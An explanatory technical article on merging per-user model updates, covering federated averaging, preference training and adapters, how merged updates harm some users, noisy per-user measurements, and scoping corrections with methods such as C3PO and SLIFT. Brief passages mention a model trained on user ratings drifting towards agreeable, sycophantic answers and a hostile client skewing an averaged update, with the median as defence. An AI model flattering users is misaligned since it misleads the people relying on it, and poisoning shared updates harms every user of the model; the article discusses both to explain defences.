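# Merging per-user model updates: when corrections that help one user make the model worse for others

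## How many users' corrections become one model

Many AI products learn from the people who use them. A phone keyboard learns new words from what people type, and a chatbot's developer retrains it on answers that people rated well or badly. A fully separate model for every person would be expensive to store and run, so developers usually combine what they learn from many users into one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves, and give everyone the same model. Engineers call the combining step merging or aggregation. A correction here is any sign that the model's output should have been different, such as a retyped word, an edited paragraph, a thumbs-down, or a complaint in the next message.

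Sharing helps because one person rarely supplies enough data to train a good model alone. But a change that fixes the model for one person also reaches people who never asked for it. Brasher, Roth and Wagle (2018), in *Sometimes You Want to Go Where Everybody Knows Your Name*, described a tension between serving all users together and serving any one of them well. They simulated users with deliberately extreme differences in vocabulary by dividing 400 emotionally loaded words from a set of reviews among them, so that each user had favourite words the others seldom used. With eight users, a model trained on one user's sentences classified that user's test sentences 2.2 percentage points more accurately than the averaged predictions of all eight models. On everybody's sentences together, the averaged predictions were 7.5 points more accurate than the single-user model.

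### Devices send changes and a server averages them

Federated learning keeps users' data on their own devices and sends the model there to be trained. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and introduced its standard rule, federated averaging. They had phones in mind, where the data are private and ordinary use supplies the labels. For example, when a model predicts the next word, the correct answer is the word the user types.

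Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random group of devices and sends each one the current model. Each device trains its copy on its own data by gradient descent, which nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss (a number measuring how wrong the model's predictions are). The device sends back the changed parameters, and the server computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \cdots + n_K w_K}{n}$$

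Here $w_{\text{new}}$ is the new shared model, written as one long list of parameters. $K$ is the number of users in the round, and $w_k$ is the version of the model that user $k$'s device returns. User $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ users. User $k$'s weight is $n_k/n$, and the weights add up to one. A user with 300 examples counts three times as much as a user with 100.

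The same rule looks more like merging if one writes $\Delta_k = w_k - w_{\text{old}}$ for the change that user $k$'s data made to the starting model $w_{\text{old}}$. The new model is then $w_{\text{old}} + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$, the old model plus a weighted mean of the per-user updates. The goal behind the rule is to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the model's mean loss on user $k$'s data. This is an average and nothing else. It has no term for how evenly the losses fall across users.

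McMahan and colleagues knew that averaging models from phone users would be difficult, because no one person's data represent the population and some people use an app far more than others. They also warned that averaging the parameters of neural networks can give an arbitrarily bad model. They tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 images. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Every round therefore begins by sending everyone the same model.

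Google has used the method on its phone keyboard for years. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) report a next-word model for US English that learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million devices, in 3,000 rounds over four to five days. They call such a model "necessarily a consensus model". A more recent system moves the computation off the phone. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how phones upload encrypted training data once, and the updates are computed on protected server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read. They also list Apple's use of federated learning for Siri and its keyboard, and projects that link hospitals or banks.

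The move changed which users' data reached the model. Under Google's older system, a Japanese-language model learned from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available during training. Most of the rest never received a task from the server, which was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and drew on all of them evenly. A user whose phone is never selected has a weight of zero, so a person's influence on a merged model depends on selection as well as on $n_k/n$.

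### Companies pool ratings, edits and replies

Chatbots and coding assistants mostly run on the developer's servers, so the developer already has the users' feedback. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), individual users of the coding assistant Copilot have supplied training data since 24 April 2026 unless they opted out. This data may include suggestions the user accepted or modified and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a single thumbs rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* describes a similar use of ratings, but the company separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy but probably makes it harder to check later whether the people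 who gave the feedback got a better model.

Preference training uses this material to change a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a large language model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, they trained the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model produced responses, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from where it started.

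The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. The gap between two scores stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first response. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap comes out the same whoever the other 30% are and whatever their reasons.

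*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the algebra that rewrites the score as a function of the language model's own probabilities. The formula for how often people prefer one response to another doesn't change, so a 70–30 split in preferences is handled in much the same way.

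Models can learn from users' edits and behaviour as well as from rankings. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) turns each edit into a pair, with the user's corrected text as the preferred response and the model's original as the rejected one. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the code-editor company Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the assistant got worse for a minority of users.

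Developers also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that the relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in an April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw three days after release.

The two routes can produce the same update. McMahan and colleagues show that if every device takes part and makes just one training step per round, using all its data, federated averaging gives exactly the step that gradient descent on the pooled data would give. Pooling therefore also weights people by how many examples they supply, unless the developer intervenes. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, capped each user at 200 prompts.

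Both routes can use adapters, which make the changes much smaller. Ordinary retraining can alter every parameter of a model, but *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 12{,}288$, as in GPT-3, and $r = 4$, the addition holds 98,304 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full table. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 then need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, which gives the change to everyone, or store it separately and load it only when needed. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) covers methods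 that use these adapters in federated learning.

### Ten users and one parameter

A model with a single parameter $w$ is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and ten users have equal amounts of data. Each user's loss is the squared distance between $w$ and that user's ideal value. If each device trains until it reaches its owner's ideal, federated averaging returns the mean of the ten ideals.

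| | Merged $w$ | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth user | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: nine want 0, one wants 10 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 100 → 81 | 10 → 9 |
| Case two: nine want 1, one wants −1 | 0.8 | 1 → 0.04 | 1 → 3.24 | 1 → 0.36 |

In case one, the model was already perfect for nine of the ten users. The tenth user's correction lowers the mean loss but makes the model worse for the other nine, and the tenth user's own loss is still 81. In case two, the merge clearly helps nine users and lowers the mean loss, but the remaining user's loss more than triples. A developer who watches only the mean would release both updates. If the users voted instead, they would reject the first update by nine to one but still approve the second.

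Neither result comes from a fault in the averaging. For squared losses the mean loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean loss} = (w - \bar{c})^2 + V$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the mean of the users' ideals and $V$ is their variance, the mean squared distance of the ideals from $\bar{c}$. Merging sets $w = \bar{c}$ and removes the first part completely. It cannot touch $V$, which is 9 in case one and 0.36 in case two. No value of $w$ does better on the mean, so better optimisation won't help. What remains is disagreement, and the only choice left is who bears it.

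The problem gets worse when some users have more data than others. Suppose the tenth user in case one has as many examples as the other nine combined. That user then gets half the weight, and the merged value is 5. The data-weighted loss, which federated averaging is designed to lower, falls from 50 to 25, so the training curve shows a clear improvement. But the model gets worse for the average person, as the plain mean loss over the ten people rises from 10 to 25.

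Real models have millions or billions of parameters, and a correction can often change mostly those that matter little to other users. The one-parameter case therefore exaggerates how directly users' corrections conflict, but conflicts still occur in real models. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) found that a merged word-prediction model was less accurate than the user's own local model for about 9% of 80,000 Reddit users.

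### Why users disagree

So far the ten ideal values have been taken as given. In practice, the tenth user in case one could want 10 for any of four reasons, and the sensible response differs for each.

Users may have different data. A nurse and a lawyer type different sentences, and neither is wrong. Because their inputs differ, a large enough model can learn to continue a sentence about dosage one way and a sentence about damages another. Harm comes from too little capacity, or from training on one person's data that overwrites what the model had learned from another's. The keyboard model of Wang and colleagues was small, with 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It could not suggest slang outside that vocabulary, however often a user typed it.

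Users may also want different things. Two people can ask the same question, one wanting a blunt sentence and the other a careful page. More capacity does not help, since the input is identical and a model with no information about who is asking cannot satisfy both. Ouyang and colleagues write that no one can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once", and suggest models that take a group's preferences as an extra input. The usual training methods instead treat conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Matters of taste have no such truth, yet these methods count the minority's answers as errors.

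Some corrections are wrong. A programmer might replace a working date function with one that fails in leap years, or a contractor might misread what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. It is right to treat these errors as noise. Asking several people the same question helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove mistakes that people share. OpenAI observed that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and collecting more ratings with that bias only reinforces it.

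It is hard to tell differences in taste from errors. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the remaining 27% was carelessness and how much was a real difference in what people wanted. Most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor to keep costs down, so for most prompts the training data contain no record of disagreement.

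The last possibility is that the user is hostile. Plain averaging offers little protection. If nine honest users submit 0, an attacker can make $w$ equal 5 by submitting 50. One defence that Yu and colleagues examine replaces the mean with the median, the middle value, which stays at 0 whatever the attacker sends. But the median also stays at 0 if the tenth user is the nurse instead of an attacker. Yu and colleagues see a fundamental conflict here, because federated learning was meant to learn from unusual participants, and a rule that limits the influence of outliers also limits theirs.

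## Measuring who gains and who loses from a merged update

A merged update harms a user if it leaves them with a worse model than they would otherwise have had. That alternative could plausibly be any of three models. Without the update, the user would still have the previous shared model. If they had never joined, they would have a local model trained only on their own data. If their device has already adapted the shared model to them, they have a personalised model, which a new release may overwrite.

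These baselines can give opposite verdicts on the same people. Divi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning*, illustrate this with invented accuracy figures for nine people using a phone keyboard. Part of their example looks like this:

| Accuracy (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
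| Local model | 73 | 71 | 61 | 55 | 69 | 65 | 74 | 68 | 75 | 67.9 |
| Shared model | 78 | 75 | 69 | 71 | 74 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 85 | 76.8 |
| New model | 75 | 72 | 68 | 96 | 97 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 77 | 79.3 |

The new model has the highest mean. It also beats the local model for all nine users, so a developer who uses that baseline finds no victims. Against the shared model, seven of the nine are worse off, and the mean rises only because users 4 and 5 gain 25 and 23 points. (The last row stands for a personalisation method, but the arithmetic is the same for any change to a model.)

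The previous shared model is the natural baseline for deciding whether to release an update, because the update would replace it. Comparing the shared model with a user's local model shows whether that user has any reason to contribute data. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this second comparison, defining harm as local accuracy minus federated accuracy when both models get the same amount of computation. Without that condition, a researcher could make sharing look good by undertraining the local model. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), sharing has a clear edge when each user has little data and users' data are similar, while local models do much better when users attach different answers to the same input.

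The personalised baseline matters when people keep training the model after they receive it. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, observe that a newly downloaded shared model may do badly for a client and improve once the client has trained it further. A client is a participant in federated learning, such as a phone, a hospital or a simulated user. They therefore use the personalised model to judge what clients get and the shared model to judge the server's success. This is reasonable if clients do retrain after each release, but most chatbot users can't, so for them the shared model is the one to test.

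### Measures that can disagree

User $k$'s change, $d_k$, is the new model's performance on that user's test data minus the baseline's. The mean change is the average of $d_k$ over users, with each user weighted equally. The share made worse is the fraction of users with $d_k < 0$. Two other measures depend only on the new model's performance. They are its performance for the worst-served tenth of users and the variance of its performance across users, which is a common measure of fairness.

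The two ten-user cases from the previous section show how far these can diverge. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| | Case one: nine want 0, one wants 10 | Case two: nine want 1, one wants −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 10 → 9 | 1 → 0.36 |
| Share made worse | 90% | 10% |
| Loss of the worst-served tenth | 100 → 81 | 1 → 3.24 |
| Variance of the losses | 900 → 576 | 0 → 0.92 |

In case one, every measure improves except the share of users made worse off, because the tenth user started so far behind that the merge narrows the gap while hurting everyone else. A developer who tracks only fairness would approve the merge. In case two, the fairness measures do show the problem.

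The share made worse has its own weakness, since it counts a tiny loss and a disastrous one alike. Divi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the size of the changes as well. They start from each user's gain over the better of the two models the user could otherwise have:

$$F_k = P_k - \max(G_k, L_k)$$

Here $P_k$, $G_k$ and $L_k$ are the accuracies of the personalised, shared and local models for user $k$. They then report the percentage of users with $F_k > 0$, the median and average gain among those users, and the median and average decline among users with $F_k < 0$. Of the nine keyboard users, 22% improve, by 24 points on average, and the rest decline, by a median of 3 points and an average of 3.6.

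They also adapt four measures of how evenly the gains are distributed: the variance of $F_k$, Jain's index, entropy and cosine similarity. Jain's index, $(\sum_k F_k)^2 / (K \sum_k F_k^2)$, equals 1 when all $K$ users gain the same amount and $1/K$ when only one user gains. Cosine similarity is the square root of Jain's index when the gains are positive, so it adds no information. A method can easily achieve low variance by giving all users equally small gains. In one of their tests, on small photographs divided among ten clients, the method with the lowest variance had a mean accuracy of 66.9%, while their own method reached 81.9% and scored better on the other three measures.

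*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2022) measures the fraction of clients whose own requirement the shared model meets, such as beating their local model. Mueller and Street (2026), in *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, count the clients that do worse than their local model by more than half a point. They also add up those clients' shortfalls and divide by the number of all clients, which gives one figure for how common and how severe the harm is. Their results include methods that improve the average but harm many clients. Across 50 hospitals predicting deaths in intensive care, one existing method raised mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients who died and on those who survived) from 66.2% to 68.1%, but left 32% of the hospitals worse off than if they had trained alone.

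A user's own average can hide losses too. Mueller and Street split each client's change in accuracy into answers that become right and answers that become wrong. On a set of drawings and photographs in different styles, one method was only 0.2 points more accurate than the local models, but 9.9% of test images went from wrong to right and 9.7% from right to wrong. A user who relied on the answers that became wrong would have good reason to complain.

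### Reddit users with better models of their own

The previous section's figure of 9% of Reddit users comes from a study by Yu and colleagues, which compared the shared model with each person's local model when most researchers reported only overall accuracy. They took one month of posts by 80,000 people who had each written between 150 and 500 posts. They trained on the earliest 90% of each person's posts and tested on the rest. The shared model was a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters. They trained it by federated averaging for 5,000 rounds, with 100 users in each round, and trained a separate local model for every person.

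They then repeated the shared training with two kinds of protection. Differential privacy limits the size of each update and adds random noise, so the model reveals little about any one person. Median aggregation is the defence against attackers described in the previous section. For a second task, they divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 simulated users with different mixtures of the ten classes. The table shows the number of users for whom the shared model was less accurate than their local model, before and after each user adapted the shared model to their own data.

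| | Reddit, shared model | Reddit, after adaptation | Photographs, shared model | Photographs, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7,377 (9.22%) | 28 (0.04%) | 1 of 100 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | 16,931 (21.16%) | 1,465 (1.85%) | 11 of 100 | 0 |
| Median | 41,720 (52.15%) | 14,809 (18.72%) | 34 of 100 | 0 |

With the median, then, most Reddit users had no selfish reason to take part.

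The users who lost out under plain averaging had written little, with small vocabularies, and their sentences resembled nobody else's. One example is just the words "gucci gang" over and over. A local model can easily predict such text. Yu and colleagues also retrained the shared model without these 7,377 users, and its mean accuracy hardly changed, at 20.01% compared with 20.02%. Even for the removed users, it fell only from 20.30% to 20.08%. So their updates had barely influenced the shared model.

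Yu and colleagues tried four ways to adapt the shared model to each user: retraining all of it, retraining only its top layer, penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for the whole population, and training the adapted model partly to imitate the shared one. Retraining only the top layer worked best when the shared model had been built by plain averaging. The users who gained most had poor local models and were already better off with the shared model.

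Adaptation improved accuracy less than the table suggests. The adapted model usually beat the local one, but adaptation recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the median. On the Reddit task, the median had lowered mean accuracy by 2.81 points, and adaptation recovered 2.12. On the photographs, it recovered 6.34 of 11.89 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median had excluded some users from the shared model so completely that the model was a bad starting point for them. Their results also seem to use whichever technique worked best on each user's test data, which would slightly overstate the benefit of adaptation.

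### The drop straight after averaging

Yu and colleagues compared finished models, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, tested each client's model immediately before and after the server averaged it with the others. They used three collections of images and gave each client 500 training images in a single style, such as clip art or quick sketches. Each client made ten passes over its data in each of 50 rounds. The model's accuracy on the client's own images dropped substantially after averaging, then recovered as the client trained again.

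To find the cause, they examined the networks layer by layer. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers called features. Training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, more strongly in deeper layers. Averaging partly undid this. The damage was slight in the early layers and accumulated with depth, because each layer received the disturbed output of the one before. The parameters had changed much less than the features. By the last step, the features no longer matched the classifier that turns them into an answer.

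The averaged model also had an advantage. Zhu and colleagues froze the features and trained a simple new classifier on them for each client's images. Features from the averaged model worked much better on other clients' images than features from a model just trained on one client's images. The drop therefore occurs partly because the averaged model is more general, and it shows up because the baseline is a personalised model. It doesn't show whether the client is worse off than with the last shared model.

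Retraining only the classifier on the client's own data recovered some of the lost accuracy, and networks that started from pretrained parameters were disrupted less. If users' devices will retrain the classifier anyway, testing the averaged model without that step overstates the harm.

### Measurements on language models

Plain averaging can also do worse than local training when the clients train language models. In *FLAME*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of twelve clients 600 training questions and 100 test questions from one of four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of tweets. Each client trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Adapters that the clients trained alone answered 78.45% of the questions correctly on average, while a single averaged adapter answered 73.58% correctly. Three earlier methods that leave each client some parameters of its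 own beat local training by 0.27 to 0.61 points, which is less than their results varied between repeated runs. The paper's new method, also called FLAME, beat local training by 2.41 points.

These clients had entirely different tasks, so they differed more than most people do. The figures are means, so we can't tell how many clients lost. The base model may matter too. The gap between plain averaging and FLAME was 7.3 points on Llama but only 1.4 on the newer Qwen3-1.7B.

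Sharing looks far better when a client has almost no data. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained text classifiers with ten clients, the smallest of which typically had about 20 examples. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the worst-served client, training alone scored 0.4 to 0.7 lower than federated averaging. Training a personal model while pulling it towards the shared one recovered only 4% to 12% of that difference.

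The result depends on the test data. If a client's examples all belong to one class, a model that has learned only to give that answer gets a perfect score on the client's own test data. Naseer and colleagues therefore tested each model on all clients' data and counted its false alarms. On each client's own test data alone, the personal models recovered 0%, −22% and 23% of the difference on the three datasets, so the ranking was no longer stable. The right test depends on what the client will need next. A model that always gives the same answer is adequate for a clinic that will only ever see one kind of case, but few clinics can be sure their cases will be so uniform.

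Averaging often seems to make clients' performance more similar. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) reports that averaged adapters for the Qwen3 language models raised the accuracy of the weakest of several clients, each with its own set of medical questions. *FedRAPP* (2026) reports that federated averaging of models that handle both images and text helped the weaker clients and made the stronger ones worse.

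*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) uses the other baseline, the model as it was before the merge. Adding four adapters one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%. A gentler way of combining them brought the score back to 70.5%. When one of the four adapters was defective, the loss from simple merging roughly doubled, to 21.7 points. A large measured loss may therefore come from one bad adapter, so it helps to check the adapters before attributing the loss to the merging method.

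### How many of the victims are real

All these counts depend on small tests. Suppose a developer gives each user's model 50 test questions before and after an update that makes no real difference to anyone. For each user, 45 results stay the same and 5 change by chance, perhaps because the model picks its words partly at random. Each of the five is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The net change is then the sum of five steps of $+1$ or $-1$. Its variance is 5, so its standard deviation is

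$$\frac{\sqrt{5}}{50} \approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5 percentage points.

Five equal steps up or down can't cancel out exactly, so half of all users appear to be worse off. About 19% appear to lose 6 points or more, and 3% appear to lose 10. With 1,000 users, the developer would find about 500 apparent losses, 31 of them of 10 points, even though none were real. The mean change over the same 1,000 users has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, so a test can measure the average very precisely and still be almost useless for identifying who lost.

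A small margin doesn't solve this. With 50 questions, the smallest possible change is 2 points, so Mueller and Street's half-point margin would not remove any users wrongly counted as losing. Some of their hospitals had only around 45 test records (15% of about 300). Yu and colleagues used no margin, and their users had between 15 and 50 test posts each, most with several words to predict. Since the shared model was better for most people, chance probably pushed more users into the losing group than out of it.

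Repeated testing helps if the questions are new. Of 1,000 users with no real change, about 188 appear to lose at least 6 points. If the developer tests those 188 on 50 fresh questions, about 35 appear to lose that much again, and after a third test about 7 remain. Asking the same questions again averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions were in the test.

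Pooling users gives larger samples. A group of 40 users has 2,000 questions, and if a tenth of the results still change by chance, the standard deviation for the group falls to 0.7 points. This works well for checking whether the update hurt groups such as nurses or people who write in Welsh. However, the developer has to choose the groups before seeing the results, and a group's average can still hide individual users for whom the model got worse.

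Another approach is to estimate how much of the spread is noise and subtract it. In the example, chance alone gives a variance of 20 squared percentage points. If the observed changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36, which leaves 16 for real differences, or a standard deviation of 4. If the mean change is a gain of 1 point and the changes follow a bell curve, about 3.3% of users would appear to lose more than 10 points, but only 0.3% really would. *Will it Merge?* (2026) similarly checks whether some adapters merge better than others by comparing the observed spread of success rates with the spread expected if every adapter had the same chance.

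Confidence limits work better for groups than for individuals. If all five of a user's changed answers are losses, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32, which is weak evidence when there are 1,000 users to test. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, a simple correction would require a user to lose 15 answers and gain none, a drop of 30 points. Naseer and colleagues apply a slightly less strict correction of this kind, but to ten comparisons instead of a thousand.

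*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) uses a bootstrap for averages over users. This method repeatedly resamples the users and records how much the average changes. It can mislead when a developer applies it to the share of users for whom the model got worse. In the example, it would give a narrow interval of about 47% to 53%, although the true share is zero. A better check is to repeat the merge with a different random seed, compare the two versions, and count how many users appear to lose. If no more users than that appear to lose from the real update, the count is no evidence that the update harmed anyone.

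## Deciding which corrections should apply to everyone

Developers can avoid some harm to other users by deciding, before training, which corrections should enter the shared model. Finding out after training which users the model got worse for takes many test questions. A correction can be right for the person who made it and still be a bad default. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That is useful to know about this person, but a shared model that learned it as a general rule would leave cheese out of everyone's pasta recipes.

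The scope of a correction is the range of users and situations in which it should change the model's behaviour. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a test for it: would every valid answer to the original request have to satisfy the correction? Let $V(x)$ be the set of answers that fully meet request $x$, and let $V(x;c)$ be those that also satisfy correction $c$. There are three possible results:

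- **Fix:** $V(x;c) = V(x)$. Every valid answer satisfies the correction, so the model should learn it as a default.
- **Spec** (short for specialization): $V(x;c)$ is smaller than $V(x)$ but not empty. The correction picks out some valid answers from among others.
- **Null:** the correction is too vague to act on, conflicts with the request, or isn't about the answer at all.

### One message, three scopes

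Li and colleagues illustrate the test with a message that combines a factual correction, a request for a kitchen analogy and an unrelated request for a poem. Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the model answers that gravity is weaker there. The user replies that the real cause is lower air pressure, then asks for an analogy from the kitchen and a poem about autumn.

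The point about air pressure is a Fix, because an explanation that gives gravity as the cause is wrong for every reader. The analogy is a Spec, because it might help, but a physics teacher could give full marks to an explanation without one. The poem is Null because it has nothing to do with explaining boiling. Training on the whole message as a single correction would push the shared model towards kitchen analogies as well as better physics.

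Whether a user's follow-up is a Fix or a Spec depends on the original request as well as the follow-up itself. For example, "Keep it under fifty words" is a Fix if the original request set that limit, and a Spec if it didn't.

The test also doesn't depend on how many people want something, so the analogy would still be a Spec if nine users in ten enjoyed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use a looser test, which feedback passes if it contains something that should apply to all future users with the same question. They had a language model apply this test to complaints and corrections from real conversations, and 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of 165 of the model's verdicts, disagreed with 7.3%, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

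In a different collection of real conversations, only 18% to 19% of the components that Li and colleagues extracted were Fixes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts whole pieces of feedback and the other counts their parts. But the stricter test would give a lower figure anyway, because it excludes advice like "Put the answer before the explanation", which is probably good for most questions but isn't necessary for a valid answer. Keeping such advice out of the defaults protects the people who would dislike it, but it also denies most people an improvement they would welcome.

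### Rules that spread too far

Earlier work on scope looked at which situations a correction should apply to, rather than which users. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied one-sentence rules such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The user has stated the scope, but a model that learns the rule may stop using emojis altogether. They called this overgeneralization.

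Their method, C3PO, teaches a model where a rule stops as well as where it applies. Take the rule that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. GPT-4 writes requests to which the rule applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python. It also writes requests that look similar but fall outside the rule, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. An existing dataset supplies unrelated requests. The model answers them all, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the rule. The training loss is

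$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{copy}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{copy}}(\text{similar})$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ teaches the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones, and $L_{\text{copy}}$ teaches it to keep giving its original answers. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly the model should preserve its old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 rules on Mistral-7B, a small language model. In the table, adherence measures how much better the new answers follow the rule where it applies, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unwanted change is the average size of the shift, in either direction, where the rule does not apply.

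| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether the rule applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO greatly reduced side effects, with some loss of adherence. But it needs a rule whose scope is already clear, and most feedback isn't that explicit. The person who wanted a kitchen analogy didn't say whether they wanted one every time, let alone whether other people should get one.

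### How SLIFT separates defaults from options

In SLIFT, the system Li and colleagues built around their test, each training example comes from an ordinary conversation and consists of a request, the model's logged answer and the user's next message. A frozen copy of the model splits that message into components that each make one point. It then classifies each component as Fix, Spec or Null, using only the request and that component. It is instructed not to treat the fact that a user asked for something as evidence that the original request required it, and to label doubtful cases Null.

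The Fixes train a LoRA adapter called the Generalist, which changes the model's default behaviour. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce without the feedback what it would do with the feedback in front of it. SLIFT goes through the logged answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compares three sets of probabilities for the next token. $p_G$ comes from the Generalist, which receives only the request. $p_H$ comes from the frozen model when it also receives the Fixes. $p_B$ comes from the frozen model without them. The Generalist minimises the average over all tokens of

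$$D(p_G \,\|\, p_H) + \lambda\, D(p_G \,\|\, p_B)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Minimising the first term teaches the corrections. The second is an anchor that holds the Generalist to its earlier behaviour, and Li and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.5.

One can work out what this anchor does. If the Generalist could choose its probabilities freely for each token, the best choice would be

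$$p_G \propto p_H^{1/(1+\lambda)}\; p_B^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

which, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is a compromise that gives the corrected model two thirds of the weight and the original model one third. Suppose the only candidates for the next word are "pressure" and "gravity". The original model gives "pressure" a probability of 20%, and the Fix raises it to 80%. The Generalist's target is then about 61%. So the anchor weakens the intended change along with any accidental ones.

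The anchor also applies only to the logged answers that contained something to fix. Unlike C3PO, SLIFT doesn't train on unrelated requests to keep their answers stable. Li and colleagues never tested the system without the anchor or with a different weight. Those tests would be worthwhile, because Stephan and colleagues' model became much worse at following a rule when they put a similar constraint on whole probability distributions for requests outside the rule's scope.

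The Specs train a second adapter, the Specialist. Once the Generalist is finished, it answers each training request again. The frozen model then compares the new answer with the user's optional wishes and writes a target for the Specialist. If the request or the answer shows that a wish is relevant, and the answer doesn't already meet it, the target is APPLY with a short note of what to change. Otherwise the target is KEEP. The Specialist learns to produce these targets from the request and the answer alone.

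When someone uses the finished system, the Generalist writes an answer and the Specialist checks it. If the Specialist returns KEEP, the user gets the answer unchanged. If it returns APPLY with a note, the Generalist revises the answer once, following the note. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard. The draft did everything the user had asked for, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan it.

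The Specialist has no information about who is asking, so it can learn that emails to managers should be brief, but not that one person likes long emails and another likes short ones.

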